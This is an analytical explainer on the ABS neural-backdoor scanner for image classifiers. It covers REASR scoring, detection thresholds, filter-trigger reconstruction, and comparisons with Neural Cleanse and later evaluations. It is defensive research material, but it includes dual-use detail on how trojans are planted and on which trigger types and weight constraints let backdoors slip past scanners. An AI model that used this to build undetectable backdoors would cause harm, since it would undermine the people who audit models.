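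A user evidently doesn't need to tune these weights to find the triggers in these models. It is less clear why a ten-thousandfold change makes no difference. Raising a compromised neuron may hardly disturb the rest of its layer, in which case f₁ and f₂ would rarely conflict, or one of the two terms may have almost no effect. Testing clean models would help decide between these explanations, because f₁ and f₂ should conflict most there, but the experiment did not include any.

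The default weights, 0.0001 for f₁ and 50 for mask size, are also hard to reconcile with the formula. Raising the activation by 100 would lower the loss by 0.01, while fully covering a single pixel would add 50, so the mask would shrink to nothing. The code probably scales the terms in a way the pseudocode leaves out.

### From ten candidates to a score

ABS runs this search once for each of a model's ten candidates. It uses 30% of the available pictures to build the patch and the rest to test it. For a CIFAR-10 model with one picture per label, that means three pictures for the search and seven for the test. If the patch built from one candidate makes the model classify six of the seven as "airplane", that candidate's REASR is 6/7, or about 86%. The model's score is the highest REASR among the ten candidates.

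REASR measures how often the reconstructed trigger works. The attack success rate uses the real trigger, which the attacker has but the scanner does not. The two rates can differ widely, for example when the real trigger always works but the search fails to find it.

A high score is strong evidence of a weakness in the model, because the scanner has found a patch that changes the model's output on real pictures. It doesn't prove that someone planted the weakness, since a natural feature of a class can sometimes pass the same test. A low score is weaker evidence that the model has no backdoor. The candidates may be confounded, but the scanner may also have missed a real trigger because the trigger was larger than the size limit, gradient descent got stuck, or the compromised neuron ranked too low to be tested.

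Liu and colleagues count a candidate neuron in a trojaned model as compromised if its REASR is within five percentage points of the highest. The CIFAR-10 models had between three and five such neurons on average, and a trigger built from any one of them worked. Patches built from failed candidates had much less effect. In the Network in Network models for CIFAR-10, the best patch for a failed candidate raised its activation by 7.6 times the original value, compared with 102 times for the compromised neurons. The highest logit rose from about 9 to 18 for failed candidates and from about 10 to 113 for compromised neurons.

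The VGG models on CIFAR-10 may be more informative about confounding. The patches raised the activation of the failed candidates by 5.8 times its original value and that of the compromised neurons by 10.7 times, a less than twofold difference. But the logit rose by only 1.4 in the failed cases, compared with 9.6 in the successful ones. Something other than the candidate's own activation must have held the logit down. Confounded neurons are a good explanation, although the curves could also have different slopes. These comparisons are a little circular because the two groups were defined by whether the patches worked, but they still show that the failed candidates were less responsive to pixels than their curves suggested.

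### How coarse the score is

Each of the seven test pictures changes REASR by about 14 percentage points, so it can take only eight values, from 0% to 100%.

Chance therefore plays a large part. A patch that works on 60% of all CIFAR-10 pictures has about a 16% probability of working on at least six out of seven. ABS also reports the best of ten candidates. If all ten patches had a true rate of 60% and their results were independent, the probability that at least one reached 86% would be about 82%. This figure is too high because the ten patches are tested on the same seven pictures, but reporting the best of ten still biases the success rate upward. With 50 pictures, 35 of them for testing, the probability that a single patch reaches 86% falls to about 0.1%, so the larger set of pictures that Liu supplies seems well worth using.

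The published scores do not quite fit the split into three and seven. One CIFAR-10 model with a single kind of trigger has a REASR of 90%, which is possible with ten pictures but not with seven. One traffic-sign model has 95%, which matches 41 of the 43 available pictures but no whole number out of 30. Liu and colleagues may have calculated these scores on all the pictures, including those used to build the patch. That would make the scores somewhat too high for both clean and trojaned models.

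### Two rules for the verdict

To decide whether a model is trojaned, Liu and colleagues propose comparing a candidate neuron's REASR score with those of other neurons in the same model. ABS picks 100 neurons at random, reconstructs a trigger from each in the same way, and counts the model as trojaned if the candidate's score is an outlier in the distribution of their scores. The random neurons' scores indicate how easily a patch can change this particular model's predictions, so a candidate's score of 60% is much stronger evidence of a trojan when the random neurons mostly score 5% than when they often score 50%.

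This comparison takes 110 searches, whereas testing the candidates alone takes ten. It also leaves open how far out a score must be to count as an outlier. Partly for this reason, Liu and colleagues report the raw REASR scores of their models and judge ABS by whether a clear gap separates the trojaned models from the clean ones. That is a reasonable way to evaluate a method on hundreds of models, but someone with a single downloaded model has no such gap to look at and needs a rule for identifying outliers.

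Later evaluators used a simpler rule. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, reran ABS from the released code and declared a model trojaned if its REASR was above 88%, a threshold they say they took from that code. The code also has a separate 80% cut-off, above which it saves every trigger as a picture. With seven test pictures, a threshold of 88% requires the patch to work on all seven, since six out of seven is 86%. With ten, one failure is allowed.

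The fixed threshold and the within-model comparison can disagree. In the ABS experiments, one trojaned traffic-sign detector, with a picture of a bomb as its trigger, had a REASR of 77%, while the clean detector reached only 5%. A fixed threshold of 88% would miss the trojaned detector. The within-model comparison would probably flag it, if random neurons in that detector score as low as the clean model did.

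Clean models' scores also vary too much for one threshold to be equally strict for every model. Qiu and colleagues found a highest REASR of about 9% for a clean ResNet18 trained on traffic signs and about 58% for a clean VGG16 trained on CIFAR-10. A backdoor would have to raise the ResNet's score by 79 points to reach the threshold, but the VGG's by only 30.

A better threshold would not have fixed every failed scan. Qiu and colleagues also trojaned models of both types while forcing their weights to stay very close to those of a clean model. The real triggers worked more than 99% of the time, yet the highest REASR of each trojaned model was within two points of its clean counterpart's. No threshold can separate scores that are practically the same, so these scans failed because of the choice of neurons or the search itself.

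### Adding the target label to the search

Liu later changed the search for TrojAI, a US government research programme that runs competitions in detecting trojaned models. The version for the first four rounds keeps the term for the candidate neuron and adds one that rewards a higher logit for the target label. In the notation above, this amounts to

new cost = cost − w₅·Z(x′)

where Z(x′) is the target label's logit on the stamped picture and w₅ is another weight. The stimulation analysis still supplies the label, because each candidate has one label that it raises more than the rest.

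The new term can prevent the search from overshooting. In the car example, the logit gains 0.0275 for each unit of α up to 70 and loses the same amount for each unit above it. The activation term always lowers the cost as α rises, but beyond 70 the loss of logit outweighs this if 0.0275·w₅ is greater than w₂, which means the weight on the logit must be more than about 36 times the weight on the activation. The lowest cost is then exactly at the peak.

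Adding the target label's logit to the cost also helps when the candidate neuron is only part of the backdoor's route through the network. The original cost gives no credit to a pixel that affects neither the candidate nor its layer, and it penalizes pixels that excite other neurons in that layer. With the logit included, a pixel is useful if it raises the target label's logit by any route. The f₂ term still penalizes changes elsewhere in the layer, so the result depends on how the cost terms are weighted.

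The added flexibility makes a successful reconstruction harder to interpret. The original search did not optimize the patch for the target label, so if the patch still sent picture after picture to one label, the neuron was very likely responsible. The TrojAI version optimizes for the label directly, as Neural Cleanse does, and may find a patch that works mostly through other neurons. Such a patch still exposes a weakness in the model, but it no longer confirms that the candidate neuron is compromised. The search could also have the same difficulty as Neural Cleanse when few pictures are available. The neuron term limits this by steering the search towards a feature the model already has, and the test on separate pictures should expose many of the patches that fit only the pictures used to build them.

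## Triggers that are image transformations rather than patches

An attacker can use a photo filter as the trigger instead of a patch. Two of the nine triggers in the ABS experiments imitate Instagram filters. Nashville gives a photo the look of a 1980s fashion picture by making it yellowish and raising the contrast. Gotham turns it black and white, with high contrast and a bluish undertone. The attacker poisons the training data with filtered images instead of images stamped with a patch.

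Liu and colleagues call this a feature-space attack. A patch puts the same pixels into every picture, while a filter changes each pixel according to its original value. Filtered pictures therefore share only more general features, such as a yellow cast with strong contrast, and a network can learn to respond to these features just as it responds to wings or antlers.

### What the filters do to a pixel

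For their filters, Liu and colleagues cite *instagram filters*, a small open-source package that imitates five Instagram filters. TrojAI, whose competitions also include filter backdoors, publishes source code for its own versions of the same five filters. These versions may differ in detail from the filters in the ABS experiments, but they show the kind of arithmetic involved.

One step of the Gotham filter mixes every pixel with 20% of a fixed dark blue, RGB (34, 43, 109). This darkens a light grey pixel from (200, 200, 200) to (167, 169, 182) and lightens a dark grey one from (20, 20, 20) to (23, 25, 38). Other steps reduce the colour saturation to a tenth and apply a contrast curve twice.

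Nashville tints dark areas blue and light areas cream, and the strength of the tint depends on how dark or light each pixel is. It then increases the contrast and saturation. Finally, it adjusts the brightness based on the whole picture, so identical pixels from different pictures can end up different.

### Why a mask and a pattern are not enough

The formula used in the patch search, x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ, with mask m and pattern Δ, can also describe triggers that aren't patches. It reproduces Gotham's blending step exactly if m is 0.2 at every pixel and Δ is dark blue throughout. But the mask values for a CIFAR-10 image would then add up to about 205, and the usual limit of 6% allows only 61, so the size penalty would rule this solution out.

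Other steps don't fit the formula at all. Suppose a filter converts a picture to grey by replacing each pixel's three colour values with their average. A red pixel of (210, 30, 30) becomes (90, 90, 90), while a light grey pixel of (210, 210, 210) stays the same. Both start with a red value of 210, so at any given position the formula must give them the same new red value, whatever m and Δ are. A filter that raises contrast might move values of 100 and 150 to 90 and 165, which widens the gap between them from 50 to 75. The formula can do this only if 1 − m is 1.5, but then m is −0.5, which is outside the mask's range of 0 to 1.

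Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) argue in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that the patch search's mask and fixed pattern can't represent a trigger that varies with the picture, and that its size limit makes no sense for a trigger that changes every pixel.

ABS can sometimes find a trigger that covers the whole picture. Its experiments included a fixed perturbation, a faint pattern added to the whole picture, which Liu and colleagues class with the patches. A mask of 0.05 everywhere can shift a colour value by up to about 13 levels out of 255, and on a CIFAR-10 picture it adds up to only 51, which is within the limit. REASR for models with this trigger was between 90% and 100%. Filters are harder because the change they make depends on the original picture.

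### Stimulation stays the same

The search for suspicious neurons needs no adjustment for filters. Stimulation sets a neuron's activation directly, so the curve doesn't depend on what kind of input would produce that activation. If a model has learned a yellow cast as a feature of "airplane", the neuron that represents it should have a peak like that of a neuron that responds to a yellow square. The ranking then works as before, although stimulating one position at a time may understate the effect of a filter, which changes the whole channel.

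The reconstruction does have to change. Liu and colleagues' search can use either of two functions to apply the trigger to the picture, one for patches and one for filters. Someone scanning an unknown model can't tell which kind of trigger to expect, so they would have to run both searches on each candidate, or 20 searches for the usual ten candidates.

### Reconstructing the filter as a matrix

The filter version starts by making three copies of the picture. In the max-pooled copy, each pixel takes the highest value in a small window around it, separately for each colour. The min-pooled copy uses the lowest value, and the average-pooled copy uses the mean. Liu and colleagues include these copies because many image transformations depend on these local statistics.

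Stacking the four versions of the picture gives each pixel 12 numbers, three colour values from each version. ABS multiplies these by a 12×3 matrix to get the pixel's new red, green and blue values. A copy of the code, *test on all*, uses the same matrix for every pixel.

The entire trigger therefore consists of 36 numbers. A patch search on CIFAR-10 has to adjust 4,096 numbers, 3,072 for colour and 1,024 for the mask. Having fewer numbers probably helps when the search has only three pictures, because a 36-number filter has much less freedom to fit the peculiarities of those pictures.

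Gradient descent adjusts the matrix to minimise

cost = w₁·f₂ − w₂·f₁ − w₄·SSIM(x, x′)

As before, f₁ is the candidate neuron's activation and f₂ is the change in the rest of its layer. The mask term has no effect here because a filter has no mask. The f₂ term doesn't suit filters well. If each position counts as a separate neuron, a filter that excites the candidate will usually excite the same channel at hundreds of other positions, and f₂ penalises those activations.

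### How SSIM limits the change

SSIM, the structural similarity index, measures how alike two pictures look on a scale from −1 to 1. It compares them window by window and averages the results. Leaving out two small constants that prevent division by zero, the score for one window is

SSIM = [2μμ′ / (μ² + μ′²)] · [2c / (σ² + σ′²)]

where μ and μ′ are the mean brightness of the window in the two pictures, σ² and σ′² are the variances, and c is the covariance, which is high when the same places are light and dark in both.

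Two identical windows score 1. If a filter halves the contrast and keeps the mean the same, σ′ is σ/2 and c is σ²/2, so the score is 1/1.25, or 0.8. If it raises the mean from 100 to 150 and changes nothing else, the score is about 0.92. A photographic negative with the same mean scores −1. If the search replaced the window with something unrelated, c and the score would both be close to zero.

This makes SSIM a reasonable substitute for the size limit. A photo filter changes every pixel but preserves edges and shapes, so its SSIM score stays fairly high. The score is lower for a transformation that erases the frog from a picture of a frog.

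Without some such limit, a high REASR would be weak evidence of a backdoor. A matrix of zeros turns every picture black, and any model, clean or trojaned, gives identical pictures the same label, so this "filter" would work on 100% of pictures even on a clean model. The cost function doesn't specifically favor black pictures, but an unlimited search could turn every picture almost entirely yellow, with much the same result.

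### What one matrix can express

The matrix consists of four blocks, A, B, C and D, each with three rows and three columns. A pixel p = (r, g, b) becomes

p′ = p·A + max·B + min·C + avg·D

where max, min and avg are the pooled colours at that pixel. Suppose that p is (120, 80, 40) and that the average colour of its window is (100, 70, 30). These are some of the possible results:

| Transformation | Weights | New pixel |
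|---|---|---|
| Convert to grey | A third of each colour | (80, 80, 80) |
| Add a warm tint | Red × 1.1, green × 1, blue × 0.6 | (132, 80, 24) |
| Blur | The window average alone | (100, 70, 30) |
| Sharpen | 1.5 × pixel − 0.5 × window average | (130, 85, 45) |

The first row is the conversion that a mask and pattern couldn't express. One matrix can also combine several of these effects. For example, a grey conversion with a blue tint and sharper edges comes fairly close to Gotham.

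Even some colour changes can't be reproduced accurately. In an evenly coloured grey area, the pixel and its three pooled values are all the same number v, so each new colour value is k·v, where k is the sum of the 12 weights for that colour. A contrast curve darkens shadows and lightens bright areas, so no single k can match it. If the curve takes grey values of 50 and 200 to 35 and 215, the first needs a k of 0.7 and the second a k of 1.075. The k with the smallest squared error is about 1.05, which gives 53 and 211. The bright area is then about right, but the shadow gets slightly lighter instead of darker.

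The formula also has no constant term, so an area where all 12 numbers are zero stays at zero. Gotham's blending step turns black into (7, 9, 22), a very dark blue, and no matrix can do this if black has the value zero. (If the model's preprocessing shifts the pixel values, some other colour will be fixed in place instead.)

Because every pixel uses the same matrix, the filter can't change the corners differently from the centre. The matrix therefore can't describe Lomo and Toaster, two of the five filters in TrojAI's code, because they add a vignette, a gradual change towards the edges of the picture. When the pooling windows are small, it also can't describe a brightness adjustment based on the whole picture, like the last step of Nashville.

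Geometric warping, which shifts parts of the picture slightly, is even further from what such a matrix can express. For example, a trigger might move a thin white vertical line on a black background one pixel to the right. The pixels immediately to the left and right of the line are both black, and their windows have the same maximum, minimum and average. Their 12 numbers are identical, so any matrix gives both pixels the same new colour. It can't reproduce the warp, which turns the right pixel white and leaves the left one black.

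A generative model, a network that produces or modifies images, can apply a style that depends on what the image shows. For example, it might turn a blue sky orange but leave a blue car unchanged. The matrix must change the sky and the car in the same way wherever they are equally smooth and equally blue.

### Results for the two filters

Liu and colleagues trojaned 44 models with the two filters. For each filter, they trojaned three models for each of seven combinations of data set and model type, one at each of the usual poisoning rates. They also trojaned one model per filter on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. On CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs, the real filters had average attack success rates between 98.7% and 100%. Accuracy on clean images fell by at most 4.6 percentage points, and for five of the seven model types it fell by less than one point or rose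 slightly.

The reconstructed filters had these REASR scores, shown with the highest score among the clean models of the same type:

| Data and model | Nashville | Gotham | Highest clean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Network in Network | 90% | 100% | 80% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 100% | 90% | 80% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet32 | 90% | 100% | 60% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet110 | 90% | 100% | 60% |
| Traffic signs, Network in Network | 98% | 100% | 33% |
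| Traffic signs, VGG | 100% | 100% | 65% |
| Traffic signs, ResNet110 | 100% | 98% | 53% |
| ImageNet, VGG16 | 100% | 90% | 20% |

Every score is at least 90%, about as good as for patches. The gap to the clean models is large for the traffic signs, but for two of the CIFAR-10 model types the smallest gap is only ten points, or one picture out of ten. Liu and colleagues report a single clean score for each model type and don't say whether a patch or a filter produced it, so it is hard to judge how often a filter search alone would raise a false alarm.

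These results are better than one might expect, since the matrix can't represent contrast curves and fixed tints exactly. This is probably because the scanner needs only a transformation that excites the same neuron as the attacker's filter. A general shift towards yellow may be enough, even if the shadows come out wrong.

Neural Cleanse, which searches for a small fixed patch, did poorly on the same filters. With the full training set, it detected 17% to 33% of the models backdoored with filters, depending on the model type. With one image per label, it detected 17% of every type. Extra images helped much less than they had with patches, presumably because they don't change which triggers a mask and a pattern can represent.

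### The weight on similarity

Liu and colleagues tested how much the weight on SSIM matters by rescanning their trojaned Network in Network models with five different values:

| Weight on SSIM | 0.1 | 1 | 10 (default) | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average REASR | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

If the weight is too high, the search barely changes the picture. A filter that lowers SSIM from 1 to 0.8 adds a penalty of 2 at the default weight, 20 at a weight of 100, and 200 at a weight of 1,000. At some point the penalty outweighs the gain in activation. The final score of 0.10 is roughly what unchanged CIFAR-10 pictures would produce, because with one picture per label, a tenth of them already have any given label.

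The default is therefore the highest tested value that still works. If a model's trigger is a stronger filter than Nashville or Gotham, the user might have to lower the weight. REASR is the same at a hundredth of the default, but the experiment included only trojaned models. A low weight allows more drastic transformations, and their effect would show up as higher scores on clean models. The patch search adds a heavy penalty above a fixed trigger size, but the filter search has no corresponding minimum for SSIM.

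### More complex transformations

Liu and colleagues claim that ABS handles only simple feature-space attacks, those that one layer of transformation can describe. They warn that complex generative models could violate its assumptions and make it ineffective.

Wang, Mei and their co-authors tested ABS on a wider range of triggers, using 20 trojaned ResNet18 models per attack for CIFAR-10 and ten clean pictures per class. ABS missed two of the models with patch triggers, seven with filter triggers, nine with triggers that slightly warped the picture, and 17 with triggers generated separately for each picture. It flagged none of the clean models. Their paper proposes a competing method, FeatureRE, although Shiqing Ma worked on both that paper and ABS.

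The seven missed filter models do not necessarily contradict the REASR scores of 90% and above. REASR is measured over pictures rather than models, as a detection rate is, so a filter that works on most pictures can still fall below the threshold. The software and the model type also differed.

ABS caught 11 of the 20 warping models, which is more surprising. One possible explanation is that warping a picture usually averages neighbouring pixels, which blurs it a little, and the matrix can reproduce blur. Another is that a patch or a colour change happened to excite the same neurons as the warp. In either case, ABS would have found a working trigger, but not the one the attacker used.

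A more flexible transformation is the obvious remedy, and later methods such as FeatureRE and UNICORN use one. But a transformation that can change the image freely can also add a realistic airplane to it, and even a clean model would then classify the image as an airplane. The search therefore needs other constraints to avoid flagging clean models as trojaned.

*Deep Feature Space Trojan Attack of Neural Networks by Controlled Detoxification* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reports that ABS could not detect its backdoored models, whose triggers were made by a generative model. *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues, 2026) reports that ABS missed three of four backdoors triggered by a hardware fault, with no change to the image.

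A better image transformation would not necessarily help with triggers that bypass the image and change activations directly. Stimulation also changes activations directly, so it might still identify the right neuron as a candidate. But ABS confirms a candidate only if it can find a change to the image that has the same effect, and such a change may not exist for these backdoors.

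## Detection rates, comparison with Neural Cleanse, and running time

Liu and colleagues tested ABS in 2019 on 177 trojaned and 144 clean models, covering seven network designs and six data sets. As far as they knew, most earlier work on such defences had used fewer than ten models.

The researchers trained 170 of the trojaned models themselves and took the other seven from earlier papers. They made 23 models for each of seven combinations of data set and network. Each of five patch triggers and two filters had three models, with poisoning rates of 1%, 9% and 50%. Each of two perturbation triggers, which change the whole picture slightly, had one. On ImageNet, which is hard to trojan, they made one model per trigger. For most combinations they also trained 20 clean models, each on a random 90% of the data and from different starting weights.

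One perturbation was the fixed faint pattern described earlier, and the other was the pixel changes from an adversarial example. Both needed a poisoning rate of 50%, because poisoning less data gave a low attack success rate. The adversarial version lowered one CIFAR-10 model's accuracy on clean images by 10.3 percentage points. A user might well notice that drop, so the model hardly counts as a successful trojan.

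ABS had one image per label, and most patches covered about 6% of the picture. The set of 170 models is large but not very varied, since the models share nine triggers, all chosen by the scanner's designers.

### Scores for patches and perturbations

These are the REASR scores, with the highest score of any clean model of the same type:

| Data and model | Patch triggers | Perturbations | Highest clean score |
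|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Network in Network | 100% | 90–100% | 80% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 100% | 90–100% | 80% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet32 | 90–100% | 100% | 60% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet110 | 90–100% | 100% | 60% |
| Traffic signs, Network in Network | 97–100% | 100% | 33% |
| Traffic signs, VGG | 100% | 95–100% | 65% |
| Traffic signs, ResNet110 | 93–100% | 98–100% | 53% |
| Traffic signs, LeNet | 100% | – | – |
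| ImageNet, VGG16 | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| Faces, VGG16 | 100% | – | 10% |
| Age groups, small network | 100% | – | 38% |
| US traffic-sign detector | 77–98% | – | 5% |

The object detector with the bomb trigger has the lowest score, 77%. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a trigger usually being harder to reconstruct for a model that has to locate objects as well as label them.

The margin between clean and backdoored models is much smaller on CIFAR-10. Two of the 20 clean VGG models reached 80%, probably because of natural features such as antlers, though most of the others stayed below 65%. Scores for filter triggers were about as good as those for patches.

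### The comparison with Neural Cleanse

Liu and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on the same models, once with the full training set and once with one image per label. They counted a success when the flagged labels included the true target, and averaged over five runs because the result depends on the random starting point. The table shows the results for patches and perturbations, with the last column recalculated from the scores for each trigger.

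| Data and model | Neural Cleanse, full data | Neural Cleanse, one image per label | ABS, as published | ABS, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Network in Network | 67% | 22% | 98% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 60% | 27% | 98% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet32 | 73% | 7% | 100% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet110 | 73% | 7% | 100% | 99% |
| Traffic signs, Network in Network | 78% | 22% | 100% | 99% |
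| Traffic signs, VGG | 60% | 22% | 99% | 99% |
| Traffic signs, ResNet110 | 67% | 33% | 98% | 99% |
| Traffic signs, LeNet | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet, VGG16 | timeout | timeout | 95% | 100% |
| US traffic-sign detector | – | – | 100% | 91% |

On the seven main combinations, Neural Cleanse's detection rate falls from 60–78% with full data to 7–33% with one image per label. ABS stays near 100% with one image per label.

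The ABS and Neural Cleanse columns have the same heading but measure different things. The Neural Cleanse figure is the share of trojaned models it detected. The ABS figure is an average REASR, the share of pictures that the reconstructed triggers caused a model to misclassify. If ten trojaned models each had a REASR of 85%, their average would be 85%, but a scanner that requires 88% would detect none of them.

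The detection rate of ABS can be estimated from the published scores. The released code flags a model when its REASR is above 88%, a rule that *BELT* (2023) also describes. Of the 133 models with patches or perturbations, 28 have individual scores, and only the bomb detector is below the threshold. The other 105 are in groups of three that share one score, and 30 of the 35 groups score 100%. If the group scores are averages, the two groups at 97% can't contain a model below 88%, the one at 93% can contain at most one, and the two at 90% can contain at most two each. ABS would therefore have detected between 127 and 132 of the 133 models, or 95% to 99%. None of the clean models exceeds the threshold.

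So the mismatch barely inflates ABS's results, at least on these models. A bigger concern is that the 88% figure comes from the same team's code, and they may have chosen it after seeing these scores.

The published averages also contain errors. Most are off by a point or so, which could be rounding, but the US traffic-sign detectors scored 97%, 77% and 98%, which average 91%, and the published average is 100%. All seven ImageNet models scored 100%, but their published average is 95%. The 100% for the detectors may be a detection rate, three out of three, but that wouldn't explain the 95%, which isn't a possible share of seven models. The filter averages are two or three points too high for CIFAR-10 and five too low for ImageNet.

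The Neural Cleanse results also have oddities, though these don't close the gap between the two methods. Most of its CIFAR-10 detection rates are multiples of 1/15 (7%, 27%, 60% and 73% are 1, 4, 9 and 11 out of 15). Each combination has 15 patch models, so the perturbation models may be missing from these results. For Network in Network with one image per label, the main comparison gives 22%, while an appendix gives 40% for what seem to be the same settings.

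Liu and colleagues also tried to improve Neural Cleanse by changing its settings and by adding altered copies of the few available images. On the VGG models, one setting raised detection from 27% to 60% but lowered the share of clean models passed from 100% to 72%. On Network in Network, the altered copies raised detection from 40% to 60% but lowered the share of clean models passed from 85% to 40%. Neural Cleanse then raised false alarms on 60% of clean models, which is too many for it to be much use.

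### How much depends on the size of the trigger

The choice of 6% patches matters more than the choice of measure. In the CIFAR-10 test, Neural Cleanse found every trigger up to 4% in size, 40% of those at 6%, and none of the larger ones. The main comparison therefore uses triggers of the size at which Neural Cleanse begins to fail. The two methods might have performed almost equally well with 2% patches and the full training set.

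Wang and colleagues had found much higher limits on trigger size for their own method. It worked with white squares covering up to 19% of the picture on traffic signs (about 14 by 14 pixels), 18% on handwritten digits and 39% on a face recogniser with 1,283 labels. They explain the differences by the size of the patches that uninfected labels need, which is generally larger when there are more labels, so a large trigger still stands out as small.

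That can't be the whole explanation, because the digits also have only ten labels. The network probably matters as well. Qiu and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse on four large networks with triggers that covered only 3.5% of the picture, one clean and one trojaned model for each network on both CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. It separated the two correctly in just one of the eight pairs. In two pairs it flagged both models and in five it flagged neither. They suspect that deeper networks extract more abstract features, which makes the trigger harder to reconstruct. (They still judged Neural Cleanse the most robust of the three scanners they examined, ABS included.)

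ABS also has trouble with large triggers. In the trigger-size test described earlier, its patch search was reliable only when the size limit was at least as large as the trigger, and the person scanning a model doesn't know the trigger's size. At the usual limit of 6%, REASR was at most 58% for triggers of 14% or more. Clean CIFAR-10 models can reach 80%, so ABS with its usual setting would miss these triggers too. It still caught triggers of 10%, which Neural Cleanse missed in the same paper.

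A cautious user could repeat the patch search with several limits. The stimulation results don't depend on the limit, so only the reconstruction has to run again, which takes about 80 seconds per limit for a small CIFAR-10 model. However, the larger limits could cause false alarms.

### Scanning without any images

Some published models come without sample pictures. To handle such models, Liu and colleagues made one picture per label by model inversion, which adjusts the pixels of an input until the model gives a chosen label a high logit. They then ran ABS on these pictures in place of real ones.

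When the method used synthetic pictures on the Network in Network models for CIFAR-10, three of the 23 trojaned models had a REASR below 80%. The classification of a synthetic picture is unusually hard to change because the search that made the picture pushed one logit far above its normal level. Suppose that a real photograph of a frog has a frog logit of 10. A patch that raises the airplane logit to 15 changes the answer. If a synthetic frog has a frog logit of 40, the same patch fails, even if it activates the right neuron.

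Twenty out of 23 is a good result for a scanner with no data. But it covers one network on one data set, and Liu and colleagues say it doesn't show that ABS generally works without images. Later detectors rely entirely on synthetic inputs. *MM-BD* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2022) searches from random starting points for the input that gives each label the largest lead over the others, and flags a label whose lead is abnormal. It needs neither clean images nor a guess about what kind of trigger the attacker used.

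### Tests by other researchers

For ordinary patch backdoors, several outside tests roughly agree with the 2019 results. *A Tale of Evil Twins* (2019) describes a separate implementation of ABS that detected hijacked CIFAR-10 models with close to 100% accuracy, but hijacked models are the easiest case for ABS. When the attack was optimised to evade ABS, accuracy fell to 40% for large triggers. In the comparison by Wang, Mei and their co-authors, ABS missed two of 20 patch models.

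In *AGNES* (2023), Dhonthi, Eiermann and colleagues trained seven small networks on traffic signs, using a red patch covering 2.5% of the picture as the trigger and a poisoning rate of 20%. Triggers reconstructed by ABS worked on 100% of pictures for six of the networks and 84% for the seventh. Those reconstructed by Neural Cleanse worked on 7% to 100%, depending on the network. They then made the patches partly transparent or changed their colour or shape, and counted the neurons from which ABS could rebuild a trigger that worked on at least 80% of the classes. ABS found no such neurons in seven of the 35 combinations of network and trigger (three for the smallest convolutional network, two for the VGG and one each for two others). A fainter patch probably has a weaker effect on any single neuron.

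Results for larger networks are worse. *FreeEagle* (2023) reports detection rates for ABS on ResNet-50 models trained on the ImageNet-R data set. Across six backdoor settings, ABS caught between 22% and 73% of the trojaned models and wrongly flagged at most 5% of the clean ones. The paper is about complex trojans, so some of these settings may lie outside what ABS was designed for. It also proposes a competing detector, and researchers seldom tune a rival's method as carefully as their own. Even so, the best rate of 73% is far below the 2019 figures. Qiu and colleagues also saw ABS fail on a small patch at a poisoning rate of 11%, which they attribute to the one-neuron assumption.

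Outside tests are scarce partly because of software limits. *NNoculation* (2020) could compare its defence with ABS on only one model, because the ABS program then available worked only on CIFAR-10. In the same experiments, Neural Cleanse identified the correct target label for two of eight backdoored models.

### Running time

Liu and colleagues measured both methods with one image per label, on a server with eight graphics processors. Times are in seconds:

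| Data and model | Labels | Stimulation | Reconstruction | ABS total | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Network in Network | 10 | 35 | 80 | 115 | 330 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet110 | 10 | 270 | 1,000 | 1,270 | 1,370 |
| Traffic signs, Network in Network | 43 | 144 | 90 | 234 | 15,800 |
| Traffic signs, ResNet110 | 43 | 480 | 1,100 | 1,580 | 50,400 |
| ImageNet, VGG16 | 1,000 | 4,320 | 600 | 4,920 | timeout |
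| Faces, VGG16 | 2,622 | 18,000 | 300 | 18,300 | timeout |

The total running time ranges from about two minutes for a small CIFAR-10 model to about five hours for the face recogniser, where stimulating neurons takes nearly all the time.

Stimulation tests every neuron, so its running time grows with the number of neurons, as Guo and colleagues also note in their survey. Reconstruction runs only on the ten best candidates, however many neurons the model has. Each reconstruction takes longer in a deeper network because every round sends the image through all the layers and back. ResNet110 therefore takes 1,000 seconds on CIFAR-10, compared with 300 for the 32-layer version.

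Liu and colleagues attribute the long stimulation times for ImageNet and faces to the number of neurons in these models. But both models use the VGG16 design and have almost the same number of inner neurons, yet the face recogniser takes four times as long. The number of images is a more likely reason for that difference. ABS traces every neuron's curves on every image, and the face recogniser needs 2,622 images, one for each label. The Network in Network results fit this explanation well, since going from 10 labels to 43 multiplies the images by 4.3 and the stimulation time by 4.1.

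The user may be able to save most of the stimulation time by using fewer images. Each run returns the logits of all the labels, so ABS can trace a label's curve without an image of that label. With 20 faces instead of 2,622, five hours of stimulation might shrink to a few minutes, but the minimum across images would be less reliable.

The running time also depends on what counts as a neuron. Dhonthi and colleagues conclude from the source code that ABS sets a whole channel at once in convolutional layers, although the 2019 paper counts every position separately. Setting whole channels cuts the number of tests about a thousandfold for a layer with a 32 by 32 grid, which makes a 35-second scan much more plausible.

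Neural Cleanse has no stimulation step but runs one search per label. On CIFAR-10 it runs ten searches, as many as ABS, and the two methods take almost the same time on ResNet110. With 43 labels, Neural Cleanse takes 32 to 68 times as long as ABS on the three networks that Liu and colleagues trained. The extra labels can't explain the whole gap, since they only multiply the number of searches by 4.3. Dhonthi and colleagues measured a smaller gap on traffic signs, with Neural Cleanse taking 2 to 13 times as long, although their ABS times seem to cover only stimulation.

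The timeouts are a little unfair to Neural Cleanse. Liu and colleagues stopped it after 96 hours on the face recognisers, but Wang and colleagues had already estimated that a full scan of such a model could take 17 days, and had used a shortcut instead. The ranking of labels by patch size settles after roughly ten rounds, so they stopped there and ran the full search only on the 100 labels with the smallest patches, plus 100 random ones for comparison. This cut the time from 5.2 hours to 1.3 on the recogniser with 1,283 labels. They also used the shortcut to detect the backdoors in both of the public face recognisers that the ABS paper lists as timeouts.

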